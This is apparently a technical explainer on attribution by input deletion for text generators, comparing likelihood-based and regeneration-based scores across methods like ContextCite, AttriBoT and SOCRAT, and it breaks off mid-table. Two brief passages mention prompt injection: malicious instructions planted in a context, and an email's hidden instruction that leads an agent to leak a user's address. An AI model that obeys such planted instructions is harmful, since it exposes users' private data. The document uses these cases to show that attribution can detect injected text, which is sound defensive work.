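# Two ways to score an input deletion on a sequence generator: likelihood of the original output and free regeneration

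## Deleting part of an input and measuring what happens to the generated sequence

Input deletion shows which parts of an input a model's output depends on. An investigator removes or blanks one part of the input, such as a sentence in a prompt, a region of an image or a sensor reading, then runs the model again and measures how much the output changes. If it barely changes, the output depends little on that part. The technique was developed around image classifiers, where the result is a single number and the change is easy to measure. Many current models instead generate sequences, such as text from language models, transcripts from speech recognisers and streams of actions from robot policies. There are two reasonable ways to measure the change in a sequence, and they can give different answers about which part of the input mattered most.

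### How a generator produces a sequence

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given an input, it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. A decoding procedure picks one of them, appends it to the text and feeds the longer text back in for the next prediction. Generators of this kind are autoregressive, meaning that each prediction takes the earlier output as part of its input. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, write one step as an "apply-and-append" operation:

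$$\bar f(X) = X \,\|\, f(X)$$

Here $X$ is the text so far, $f(X)$ is the next token and $\|$ joins the two. Applying $\bar f$ a hundred times generates a hundred tokens.

In that formulation, $f$ always picks the top-scoring token. Many systems sample instead, so a token with probability 0.9 is picked nine times in ten. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability*, point out that a different random seed can produce a different token, and with it a different explanation. Deletion experiments have the same problem, because two runs may differ even when the input is unchanged.

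The probability of a whole output follows from the step-by-step predictions. Write $x$ for the input, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ for the output tokens, and $y_{<t}$ for the prefix, the output tokens already in place when the model predicts token $t$. Then

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Products like this shrink very fast. A thousand tokens with probability 0.9 each have a joint probability of about $2 \times 10^{-46}$, which is awkward to store and hard to interpret. Taking the natural logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the same output then has a log-probability of about −105, measured in nats. A log-probability is zero for a certain event and negative for any other. Differences are easier to interpret than levels, since a fall of 0.69 nats halves the probability and a fall of 2.3 nats divides it by ten.

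### Deletion on a classifier

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Suppose it gives "goldfish" a high probability. An experimenter can measure the effect of deleting a region by blanking it out, running the classifier again and seeing how far the probability of "goldfish" drops. The experimenter has to choose how to blank out the region, but not what to measure.

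Zeiler and Fergus (2014) used such drops to find the regions that mattered, covering one patch of a picture after another and tracking the class probability. Researchers then turned the same measurement on heatmaps, which colour each pixel of an image by its supposed importance to the classifier, in order to grade them. The grading procedure started as "pixel flipping" on handwritten digits, where, according to *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015), it showed that heatmaps could pick out the properties that decided the classification. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to colour photographs. They took the region that the heatmap ranked highest, replaced its 9 × 9 pixels with random values, recorded the classifier's score $f$, and went on to the next region. Their summary number is the area over the resulting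 curve:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

where $x^{(0)}$ is the intact image, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, $L$ is the number of replacements, and the angle brackets average over images. A heatmap that ranks the regions well makes the score collapse early, which gives a large area. Samek and colleagues ran this on 5,040 images from each of three collections, replacing 100 regions per image, or 15.7% of the picture. One heatmap method, layer-wise relevance propagation, came out ahead of two rivals on all three.

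The names "deletion curve" and "insertion curve" come from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018). The deletion curve plots the class probability against the fraction of pixels removed, most important first. The score is the area under the curve, and lower is better. The insertion curve starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better. On ResNet50, a standard image network, RISE heatmaps scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM, which needs access to the network's internals.

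Petsiuk and colleagues also found that a blank patch is itself an input, a problem that can be reduced but not eliminated. If the restored pixels form an oval on a plain canvas, the classifier may label it a balloon. To reduce this effect, they used blurring for insertion. For deletion they used a constant value instead, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. Deleting a sentence from a prompt can leave a similar artifact, such as a pronoun with nothing to refer to.

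The curves are supposed to measure faithfulness. Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, describe this as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's decision mechanisms, and they distinguish it from plausibility, which is how understandable the explanation is to people. For example, a classifier might recognise a car largely by the road under it. A heatmap that highlights the road would then be right about the classifier, even though it would fail a comparison with a human-drawn box around the car. Deletion tests the heatmap against the model rather than human opinion. This fits with Samek and colleagues, who insist that a heatmap represents the classifier's view and need not match human intuition.

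All of this assumes agreement on which quantity should fall when part of the input is deleted. For a classifier, the obvious choice is the probability of the predicted class.

### From one number to a sequence

A generator has no equally obvious quantity to measure. Zhao and Shan note that a classifier needs one set of importance scores per input, while a generator needs a separate set for every token it produces. Measuring the drop in probability, as is done for classifiers, gave them trouble even for a single token. Because a specific token competes with the whole vocabulary, its probability was so sensitive that it often fell almost to zero whether they kept the supposedly important part of the input or removed it. The drop was then close to the original probability in both cases, so it couldn't distinguish important parts of the input from unimportant ones. They switched to measuring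 the distance between the full next-token distributions.

Feedback causes a worse problem, which no choice of distance removes. Suppose a deletion changes the first output token. The model then predicts the second token from both an altered input and an altered prefix, so any change at step two mixes the effect of the missing text with the effect of the new first token. By step fifty the output may be about something else, and "the probability of the fiftieth token" no longer refers to the same thing in both runs. The experimenter has to decide whether to give the model the prefix from the original output or the one it has just generated.

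Work on images had already produced an example of each choice. Petsiuk and colleagues applied their method to a captioning model that had written "A horse and carriage on a city street." They masked parts of the photograph and recorded

$$P(w_k \mid I, w_1, \dots, w_{k-1})$$

the probability of word $w_k$ given the image $I$ and a fixed partial sentence. This gave them one heatmap for "horse" and another for "carriage". The sentence could be any sentence at all, and they also made a map for "white", a word that does not occur in the caption. At no point did the procedure require a new caption.

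*Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) instead ran the detector afresh on each partly hidden image and measured the similarity between the original detection and the new output. An object detector returns a set of detections for an image, so there is no single class probability to track. The resulting plot looks much like an ordinary deletion curve, but its vertical axis shows how closely the new output resembles the original, not how probable the original still is. This substitution matters little for a typical object detector, which doesn't feed its output back into itself, but it changes what the experiment measures on a generator that does.

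### Teacher forcing and free running

The vocabulary for these two choices comes from the training of recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry forward an internal summary called the hidden state. In *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*, Williams and Zipser (1989) described the already common technique of replacing the network's actual output with the correct value, wherever one is available, in all later computation. They called it "teacher forcing". The training error compares the network's prediction with the correct value before the replacement, so the network still has to predict every step, but its wrong predictions are not fed into later steps.

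In ordinary use, a sequence generator takes its own earlier outputs as inputs. *Professor Forcing* (Lamb, Goyal and colleagues, 2016) calls this mode "free-running" or "closed loop", and calls teacher forcing "open loop". In a voice synthesis network trained in the usual way, the hidden states under the two modes occupied clearly distinct regions by step 500. Training a second network to tell the modes apart, while the generator learned to fool it, reduced the average distance between the two sets of states from 22.8 to 16.4.

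The same distinction still appears in current work on transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Yang and colleagues define a training loss that counts wrong next-token predictions given the correct prefix, and a test loss that checks only the last token after the model has generated its whole chain of reasoning.

### The two scores

The distinction carries over from training to deletion with one small adjustment. Let $x$ be the full input, $x'$ the input after the deletion, and $y$ the original output, which the model produced from $x$.

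The teacher-forced score is the change in the likelihood of $y$ when $x'$ replaces $x$, with the original prefix in place at every step. Its usual form is the log-probability drop:

$$D = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x') = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p(y_t \mid x', y_{<t})}$$

The "teacher" is now the model's own earlier output, not a correct answer. If a speech recogniser produced a wrong transcript, $D$ measures how strongly the deleted audio supported that wrong transcript. $D$ is positive when the deletion makes the original output less likely and negative when it makes that output more likely.

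The free-running score is the difference between what the model generates from $x$ and what it generates from $x'$, each run continuing from its own prefix. A comparison function turns the generated outputs into a number. In the simplest case it is a function $g$ of one output, such as 1 for a completed task and 0 for a failure, and the score is

$$F = \mathbb E_{z \sim p(\cdot \mid x)}\, g(z) \;-\; \mathbb E_{z' \sim p(\cdot \mid x')}\, g(z')$$

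where $\mathbb E$ stands for the average over many rollouts, that is, complete runs of the generator. Other comparison functions, text similarity for instance, take a pair of outputs at once, and the score is then an average over pairs.

Once $y$ is given, the model's probabilities completely determine $D$, but $F$ is undefined until someone chooses a comparison function that specifies what counts as a difference.

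### A ten-token example

The choice between the two scores can reverse a conclusion, as a small example shows. A model reads some instructions and writes ten tokens. The first token gives a route, "left" or "right", and the other nine are wording. The original output starts with "left", and with the full input, each of its ten tokens has probability 0.9 given the tokens before it.

For example, the instructions might contain a sentence S, which states that the road on the right is closed, and a sentence R, which asks for a certain style of phrasing. Deleting S lowers the probability of "left" from 0.9 to 0.5 and changes nothing else. Deleting R lowers the probability of each of the nine wording tokens from 0.9 to 0.7 and does not affect the route.

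For S, only one term of the sum in $D$ is non-zero:

$$D_S = \ln \frac{0.9}{0.5} = 0.588$$

For R there are nine equal terms of 0.251 each:

$$D_R = 9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.7} = 2.262$$

For the free-running score, let $g$ be 1 if the model goes left and 0 if it goes right. Deleting S lowers the chance of going left from 0.9 to 0.5, a change of 0.4. Deleting R leaves it at 0.9, a change of 0.

| Deleted sentence | Probability of "left" | Probability of each wording token | Log-probability drop (nats) | Change in the chance of going left |
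|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.9 | – | – |
| S | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.588 | 0.4 |
| R | 0.9 | 0.7 | 2.262 | 0 |

Deleting R lowers the log-probability of the original text almost four times as much as deleting S does, but it changes only the phrasing, whereas deleting S changes how often the model turns right. The exact original text has a 35% chance of appearing with the full input, 19% without S and 3.6% without R. In a thousand rollouts, the model would turn right about 100 times with the full input, about 500 times without S and about 100 times without R.

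This result depends partly on the choice of $g$. A comparison function that counted matching words would also detect the loss of R. All four numbers follow exactly from the stated probabilities, so the reversal does not come from sampling noise, and running more rollouts would not make the two rankings agree.

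## Scoring the original output by its change in likelihood

Computing the log-probability drop $D$ means running the model over text that already exists. For one deletion, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the full input $x$ with its usual decoding procedure and save the output tokens $y$.
2. Join $x$ and $y$ into one sequence, run the model over it once, and read off the log-probability of each token of $y$.
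3. Delete part of the input to get $x'$, join $x'$ to the same $y$, and read off the log-probabilities again.
4. Subtract the second set from the first, token by token, and add up the differences.

Steps 2 and 3 take little compute because a transformer computes a next-token distribution at every position of a sequence in a single forward pass (one run of the network from input to predictions). The distribution at the last token of $x'$ gives the probability of $y_1$, the one at $y_1$ gives that of $y_2$, and so on. Scoring a 500-token output therefore takes one pass, whereas writing it takes 500. Only step 1, when the model writes $y$, involves sampling, so repeating the scoring on the same $y$ gives the same number apart from rounding error.

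The differences in step 4 are worth keeping along with their sum because they show whether a deletion affected one decisive word, like sentence S in the ten-token example, or the wording throughout, like sentence R. These token-level differences can be misleading, though. If the output repeats the deleted content early on, later tokens can stay likely because the prefix still contains it.

### One sentence at a time

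Repeating steps 3 and 4 for every input sentence gives each one a leave-one-out score. An input of 100 sentences needs 101 forward passes, one for the full input and one per deletion. These scores are the most literal measure of what each sentence contributed, and *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) treats them as the standard that faster methods should reproduce.

These scores can also be badly misleading when sentences overlap. If two sentences both state a date, deleting either one barely changes the likelihood of the original output, so both look irrelevant. *Cited but Unused* (2026) describes the same problem for retrieved documents and adds that the model may also know the answer from training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) studies that case.

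### ContextCite: many random deletions and a linear fit

The alternative is to delete many randomly chosen sentences at once and then work out which ones mattered. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to language-model responses in *ContextCite* and gave the problem its current name, context attribution. Most later work on likelihood-based deletion in language models extends their method or uses it as a baseline.

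They split the context into $d$ sources, usually sentences. A vector $v$ of zeros and ones specifies which sources to remove (0) and which to keep (1), and $f(v)$ is the probability of the original response given what remains. ContextCite draws $v$ uniformly, so each sentence has an even chance of disappearing, computes $f(v)$ with the procedure above, and converts it to log-odds:

$$g(v) = \ln \frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)}$$

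After a few dozen draws, Cohen-Wang and colleagues fit a linear model to the log-odds, $g(v) \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$, and use the weight $w_i$ as the score of sentence $i$. They chose log-odds because probabilities are limited to the range from 0 to 1, which makes them awkward to fit with a linear model. The probability $f(v)$ of a long response is tiny, so its log-odds nearly equal its log-probability. The weight is then roughly the average drop in log-probability when sentence $i$ is removed, taken over contexts in which about half of the other sentences are also missing.

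The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero, which lets the method work with few random deletions. In one example, a response by Llama-3-8B about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences and ContextCite used 32 deletions. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 measurements. LASSO can approximate them if only a few sentences matter, and in the summarisation and question-answering data that Cohen-Wang and colleagues examined, few sentences changed the probability of a statement by a factor of two or more. The assumption that few sentences matter is less reliable for longer and messier inputs. *Tokengeist* (2026) applied ContextCite to multi-turn agent conversations with a median of 77 sentences, using 64 deletions each, and called the fit "underdetermined by construction".

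A small calculation shows how the linear weights differ from leave-one-out scores. Suppose a model gives its original answer a probability of 0.9 when it has the information it needs and 0.1 when it doesn't (log-odds of 2.2 and −2.2). Two sentences, A and B, carry that information. They either state the same fact, so the model needs only one of them, or are two steps of an argument, so it needs both. The unpenalised weight of A is the average log-odds with A present minus the average with A absent.

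| Score for each sentence (log-odds) | Either sentence is enough | Both sentences are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 4.4 |
| Linear fit over all four combinations | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Random deletion detects the duplicated fact that leave-one-out misses. But the weights are identical in the two columns, so we can't tell from them whether A and B duplicate or complete each other. For a short input, it seems worth computing both.

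ContextCite can also score a single statement, say tokens $i$ to $j$ of a response $R$ to a query $Q$ with context $C$. The quantity of interest becomes

$$p(r_i, \dots, r_j \mid C, Q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

so the earlier part of the response stays in place as a prefix while the context changes. This is teacher forcing applied to a stretch of the output, and it matters in practice because different sentences of an answer usually rest on different sources.

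### How Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores

Two measures evaluate methods that attribute a response to its sources. The top-$k$ log-probability drop is the fall in the original response's log-probability when the $k$ highest-scoring sources are removed together. This is $D$ for a deletion chosen by the attribution method, and a better method should choose a deletion that lowers the log-probability more. The linear datamodeling score evaluates the whole set of weights using random deletions. The effect of each deletion is predicted by adding up the weights of the sources that remain, and the score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities.

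The test used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets: questions about a Wikipedia article, questions that require several documents, and news summarisation. The models were Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. With only 32 deletions per response, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and a sentence-similarity baseline, and more deletions could improve it further. Attention weights came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. No method can beat leave-one-out at $k=1$, because leave-one-out picks the most damaging single deletion, so another method can only do better at larger $k$ or on the rank correlation.

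Both measures are built on the likelihood of the original response, so they can show that ContextCite predicts that likelihood well, but not that it is the right thing to predict. The applications offer some outside evidence that it is. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only the top-scoring sources and had Llama-3-8B answer again, its answers improved on two question-answering datasets. They also planted malicious instructions in the context, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time.

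A high score means that a source led the model to write something, whether or not the source supports it. If a model misreads a sentence and states a falsehood, the misread sentence should score high. To check a statement, Cohen-Wang and colleagues showed the model the sources that scored highest for it and asked whether the statement followed from them. The model's answers predicted correctness substantially better than its answers after rereading the entire context.

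### Making the scores cheaper

Liu and colleagues returned to leave-one-out and looked for ways to reduce its computation. They combined four shortcuts, which they called AttriBoT, and targeted two large models, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion.

Caching is the only one that in principle leaves the results unchanged. A transformer's internal values at each position depend only on the tokens up to that position, so the program can reuse the full run's values for everything before the deleted sentence. Averaged over all deletions, this saves about half the arithmetic, and the measured speed-up was 1.6×.

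The hierarchical shortcut deletes whole paragraphs first, keeps the few with the largest drops, and scores individual sentences only within those. For a document of ten paragraphs with ten sentences each, exact leave-one-out makes 100 passes over 99 sentences, processing 9,900 sentences in total. The shortcut makes ten passes over 90 sentences to score the paragraphs and, if two are kept, 20 passes over 19 sentences to score their sentences. The total is 1,280, about an eighth as many. For this to work, a paragraph's drop has to be close to the sum of its sentences' drops, and on the HotpotQA dataset the two had a correlation of 0.97.

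A third saving comes from having a smaller model of the same family score the large model's output. On HotpotQA, the scores from the 8-billion-parameter Llama correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion one, and even a 1-billion model reached 0.88. This depends on teacher forcing, which lets the small model estimate the likelihood of an answer it might not be able to write. Under free regeneration, it would write its own answer instead. The small model can also select spans for the large model to rescore. Ten spans chosen by the 8-billion model included 85% of those that stood out under the 70-billion model.

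Together, the shortcuts gave speed-ups of more than 300×, which made scoring a response 30 times faster than writing it. The fastest settings lose accuracy. At the 300× speed-up, mean average precision, a measure of how near the top of a ranking the right items fall, dropped by about 10% when measured against sentences that people had marked as important in HotpotQA. Liu and colleagues also report that AttriBoT matches ContextCite with orders of magnitude less compute. They compared both methods with exact leave-one-out, which ContextCite doesn't try to estimate, so the comparison probably favors AttriBoT.

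*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, a method that moves the heavy computation into a one-time training stage. AT2 uses attention weights, which measure how strongly each attention head in a transformer draws on each earlier token. In training, it makes 32 random deletions on each of 2,000 examples and learns how much weight to give each head when predicting the resulting drops in the original output's likelihood. This takes roughly 64,000 forward passes. After that, scoring a new output takes less than half the time of a single pass, with accuracy comparable to a ContextCite-style fit that uses many deletions. The paper also applies AT2 to reasoning models, treating the final answer as the output and the model's written reasoning as the input to delete from.

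How few model runs could possibly be enough? Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, answered this for leave-one-out scores under one assumption. They replace the choice between keeping and deleting a token with a dial that gradually suppresses attention to it, and expand the score as a Taylor series around the full prompt. Backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, gives the first-order terms for all tokens at once. Random projections estimate the higher-order terms, and the tokens with the largest expected errors get an exact evaluation. If the higher-order terms shrink fast enough, a condition called stability, the number of evaluations required for an error of about $\varepsilon$ grows as

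$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

and doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. Going from an error of 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the count by about 14. Liaw and colleagues also proved that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The method needs gradients, and "deleting" a token here means masking attention to it instead of removing it from the text. They tried it on Llama-3.2-1B, which is a very small model, so the evidence that stability holds for large ones is still thin.

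### What Captum and SHAP compute

Two widely available software libraries implement the teacher-forced score, but in some cases one of them computes a different score under the same name.

Captum is an open-source library for explaining models built in PyTorch. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani and Yang, 2023) introduced its functions for text generators. Captum's source code follows the procedure almost literally. It runs the model on the altered input, looks up the log-probability of the first original token, and appends that token even if another was more likely. It repeats this for each remaining token in the original output, then adds up the log-probabilities. According to Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes*, users can switch to a single pass over the whole sequence, which is faster but may give slightly different values. If the user supplies no output to score,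 Captum generates one and by default stops after 25 tokens, so the scores may cover only the beginning of an answer.

SHAP is a library for computing Shapley values, which average the effect of one part of the input over many combinations of the other parts. With its TeacherForcing class, that effect is the change in the log-odds of each token in the original output. The output doesn't have to come from the model. SHAP's *Custom text generation and debugging biased outputs* supplies the sentence "They love their vodka!" and traces the word "vodka" back to words in the input to look for bias.

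All this requires a model that exposes its probabilities. When the model is a function that returns only text, the TeacherForcing class works differently:

1. It runs the model on the altered input and collects the new text.
2. It feeds that new text to a second model, the similarity model, as input.
3. It reads off the log-odds that the similarity model assigns to the original output.

Here the model under study regenerates its output from its own prefix, and the second model only measures how well the new text predicts the original output. The SHAP documentation describes this score as an approximation of the log-odds, but in the previous section's terms it is a free-running score with a likelihood as its comparison function.

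SHAP's *Text to Text Explanation* runs both modes on one news article, for which a summarisation model had written a sentence beginning "New Welsh Rugby Union chairman Gareth Davies". With real log-odds, a phrase about Davies succeeding a deposed predecessor contributed most to the word "New", at 1.057, followed by two phrases about him becoming chairman. With the similarity model, the top contribution was 0.332, from a passage about three players moving to a French club. That passage had contributed 0.014 in total with real log-odds. This example covers one word of one summary, so it doesn't show how often the modes disagree, but it is a good reason to check which mode produced a given heatmap.

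### Images and captions

Vision-language models take a picture and a question and write text, so the deletion and insertion curves from image classification carry over once something replaces the class probability. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, used the mean log-likelihood of the model's own original output, rescaled so that the intact image scores 100 and a blank image scores 0. For a single image the rescaled value works out as

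$$100 \left( 1 - \frac{D(x')}{D(x_{\text{blank}})} \right)$$

where $D(x')$ is the log-probability drop for the partly deleted image and $D(x_{\text{blank}})$ the drop for a completely blank one. The number of tokens cancels, so averaging over tokens and summing over them give the same result here, which is not generally true when outputs differ in length.

They tested their heatmaps on Qwen2.5-VL-3B with 1,000 images from each of three datasets. On COCO captions, removing the 5% of pixels that their heatmap ranked highest lowered the score to 71, compared with 86 for Grad-CAM. A score of 71 means that removing those pixels caused 29% of the likelihood loss caused by blanking the entire picture. With 30% of the pixels removed, the scores were 50 and 78. The insertion results were less clear. With 30% of the pixels restored, their method scored 45.2, compared with 45.7 for ATTN-LRP.

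On the OpenPSG dataset, all seven heatmap methods scored below zero when only 5% of the pixels had been restored, meaning the original text was less likely given a few fragments on a blank canvas than given no picture. This resembles the problem Petsiuk and colleagues had with ovals that looked like balloons, since a few scattered fragments also form a strange picture.

Rescaling makes scores comparable across images, but it hides the size of $D(x_{\text{blank}})$. If a model bases a caption mostly on the question and general patterns learned in training, blanking the image barely lowers the caption's likelihood, and dividing by that small drop turns minor fluctuations into large scores. Reporting the unscaled drop as well would show when this happens.

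### Actions in an agent's log

An agent is a language model that works in steps, calling tools and reading the results. Its log contains user messages, retrieved memories, tool outputs and its own earlier actions. In *The Why Behind the Action*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to explain a particular action $a$ from such a log. They score the action by likelihood throughout and never have the agent generate a new one.

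Their first stage replays the log from the beginning, adding one component at a time, and records how much each addition raises $\log p(a)$. Each component is scored with everything later in the log absent, so this isn't strictly deletion. The scores also depend on order, so a tool output that repeats something earlier in the log adds little, even if it would have been enough by itself.

The second stage takes the components with the largest gains and scores each sentence $s$ inside them. Write $C$ for the log up to and including the component, and $C \setminus s$ for the same text without the sentence. Qian and colleagues add two terms:

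$$\text{Drop} = \log p(a \mid C) - \log p(a \mid C \setminus s)$$

$$\text{Hold} = \log p(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid C)$$

Drop is the ordinary log-probability drop. Hold measures how well the sentence supports the action with no other context. In the sum, $\log p(a \mid C)$ cancels, which leaves

$$\log p(a \mid s) - \log p(a \mid C \setminus s)$$

So the combined score compares the action's likelihood given the sentence alone with its likelihood given everything except the sentence. It doesn't use the action's likelihood in the situation that actually occurred. The score may be a reasonable way to rank sentences, but it doesn't estimate the effect of deleting one.

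In one case, an agent reads an email containing a hidden instruction and leaks the user's address. The instruction gets the highest score. This shows that it made the logged action more likely, but it doesn't show what the agent would have done without the instruction.

The quantitative test used only eight logs from Llama-3.1-70B, in which five annotators marked the sentences responsible. All five had marked the top-ranked sentence in 93.75% of cases for the combined score, and in 81.25% for both leave-one-out and ContextCite. These percentages equal 15/16 and 13/16, so the combined score probably led by two cases. The test also measures agreement with people, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has since provided over 1,300 annotated logs. One of its reference methods applies leave-one-out to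 whole components and scores each by the drop in the logged action's mean log-likelihood per token.

### Access to the probabilities

The teacher-forced score needs the probability of a continuation that the user supplies. Many interfaces return log-probabilities only for text that the model has just generated, which isn't enough, because the model may generate something else after a deletion. Users who run a model with downloadable weights can avoid this problem by placing the original output at the end of the prompt, since common serving software can return a log-probability for every token of a prompt.

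Commercial services are more restrictive. According to Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, GPT-5 and Claude provide no log-probabilities, while GPT-4 and Gemini provide them only for the few most likely tokens. The article predates the current flagship models and doesn't cover log-probabilities for supplied continuations, so the vendors' current documentation is a better source for which services return them today.

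If the service returns a list of top tokens and lets the user supply the beginning of the model's answer, the user can still get a lower bound on the drop in likelihood, though this takes many more calls. The user steps through the original output with one call per token and looks for the next original token in the list. If it is missing, its probability is at most that of the last token listed. For example, if a token had probability 0.9 with the full input and is missing after the deletion from a list that ends at 0.01, its log-likelihood fell by at least $\ln 90$, or 4.5 nats.

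An open model could also score the commercial model's text, as in AttriBoT. Liu and colleagues tested this only within a family, Llama for Llama and Qwen for Qwen, and it is unclear how well it works when the two models come from different developers. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) assumes that proprietary models often return only text. Its method converts that text into a number after each change to the input, so the model must write a new output every time.

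## Regenerating the output and comparing the results

Regeneration needs nothing from a generator except its output. It therefore works on services that hide their probabilities, on agents that call tools, and even on people. For one deletion, the procedure is:

1. Run the generator several times on the full input $x$ and save the outputs.
2. Delete part of the input to get $x'$, and run the generator several times on $x'$.
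3. Apply the comparison function to the outputs and average the results.
4. Restore the deleted part and repeat steps 2 and 3 for the next one.

The experimenter never supplies a prefix, although the original output may still serve as a reference text for judging the new ones.

### From changed inputs to a map of influence

An early version of this procedure predates large language models. In *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017) wanted to know which words of a sentence were responsible for which words of its translation. Their method, SOCRAT, makes 50 to 100 variations of the input sentence and collects a new output for each. The variations come from a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a sentence into a list of numbers and can turn slightly altered numbers back into a similar sentence.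 This mostly replaces words instead of deleting them, which tends to produce more natural sentences but gives the experimenter less control over what changes.

For each word $y_j$ of the original output, SOCRAT then fits a logistic regression:

$$P(y_j \in \tilde y \mid \tilde x) = \sigma\big(\theta_j^\top \phi(\tilde x)\big)$$

Here $\tilde x$ is a changed input, $\tilde y$ is the new output, $\phi(\tilde x)$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which original input words remain, and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. A large weight between an input word and an output word means the output word tends to disappear when the input word does. The weights form a graph with input words on one side and output words on the other. A final step splits the graph into groups by cutting as little total weight as possible, accounting for how uncertain each weight is.

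Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested SOCRAT on a translator with a planted fault. They took about 6,000 English–French pairs in which the French used the informal "tu", added "However" to the start of the English, and trained the translator on these and a million ordinary pairs. It then translated "However, you might think this is good" with "tu", and SOCRAT linked "tu" to "However". When they removed "However" and translated the sentence again, the French became formal. This check is a simple case of free regeneration, with one deletion and one new output to compare with the original. They also applied SOCRAT to translations by a native speaker of German, which no method based on model likelihoods could have handled.

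SOCRAT checks whether a particular word occurs anywhere in the new output. This suits translations of one sentence, but a language model can answer the same question in many different words. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2025) instead measures a single distance between the whole original answer and the whole new one. It uses Word Mover's Distance, which represents each word as a point in a space where similar words lie close together, and finds the least total movement needed to turn the words of one text into those of the other.

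The rest of gSMILE resembles ContextCite, except that it drops or replaces single words of the prompt and fits its linear model to this distance instead of the log-odds of the original response. The fit gives more weight to prompts closer to the original. Each coefficient scores a prompt word's effect on the answer as a whole, so it can't show which part the word affected.

It is also unclear how well a linear model describes these distances. For the prompt "What is the meaning of life?", the fit for GPT-3.5 explained 71% of the weighted variance with 32 changed prompts, but only 43% with 256. For Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, the figure fell from 71% to 24%. The values at 32 probably overstate the fit, since a linear model can fit a few noisy points well by chance. Dehghani and colleagues warn that removing a single word can change an answer disproportionately, which makes a linear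 approximation less reliable.

### Choosing a comparison function

Most comparison functions for text belong to one of the following types.

| Comparison function | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Token overlap | How many tokens two outputs share, either position by position or anywhere in the text | A paraphrase looks like a change |
| Embedding similarity | How closely two texts' embeddings (vectors that a separate model computes to represent meaning) point in the same direction | "Turn left" and "turn right" can look nearly identical |
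| Entailment | How strongly a classifier indicates that the new output implies a statement from the original | Errors by the classifier become errors in the score |
| Task outcome | Whether the output achieved a goal, such as a correct answer or a completed task | Changes that don't affect the goal are invisible |

The ten-token example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose each wording token matches the original with the stated probability, whichever route the model takes. With the full input, a new output then matches the original in 9.0 of its ten positions on average. Deleting sentence S, which affects the route, lowers this token overlap by 0.4, to 8.6. Deleting sentence R, which affects the phrasing, lowers it by 1.8, to 7.2.

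With token overlap as the comparison function, R matters more than S, as it does with the log-probability drop. With the route as the comparison function, only S matters. Both scores are free-running, and an experimenter could calculate them from the same rollouts. The reversal in the original example therefore came from choosing the route as the outcome, not from regeneration alone.

The same thing happens with real models. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, gave a model a list of facts about a person and asked for a short biography. Various attribution methods then selected the facts behind one sentence of it. To evaluate a selection, Rezaee and colleagues regenerated the biography twice, once from the selected facts alone and once from everything else. Write $x_S$ for the selected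 facts, $x \setminus x_S$ for the rest, $y_T$ for the target sentence, and $\mathcal F$ for a function that measures how well the new text preserves the target sentence. They defined

$$\text{Sufficiency} = \mathcal F\big(\text{LLM}(x_S),\, y_T\big)$$

$$\text{Comprehensiveness} = \mathcal F\big(\text{LLM}(x \setminus x_S),\, y_T\big)$$

A good selection has high sufficiency, because the generator reproduces the sentence from the selected facts alone, and low comprehensiveness, because it does not reproduce the sentence without them. The "faithfulness gap" is sufficiency minus comprehensiveness.

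They calculated the gap with entailment and with embedding similarity. For comparison, they also calculated it from the likelihood of the original sentence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which is a teacher-forced measure. These are some of the gaps for Llama-3.1-8B:

| How the facts were selected | Entailment | Embedding similarity | Likelihood of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI, their own trained network | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
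| Matching words in the fact and the sentence | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
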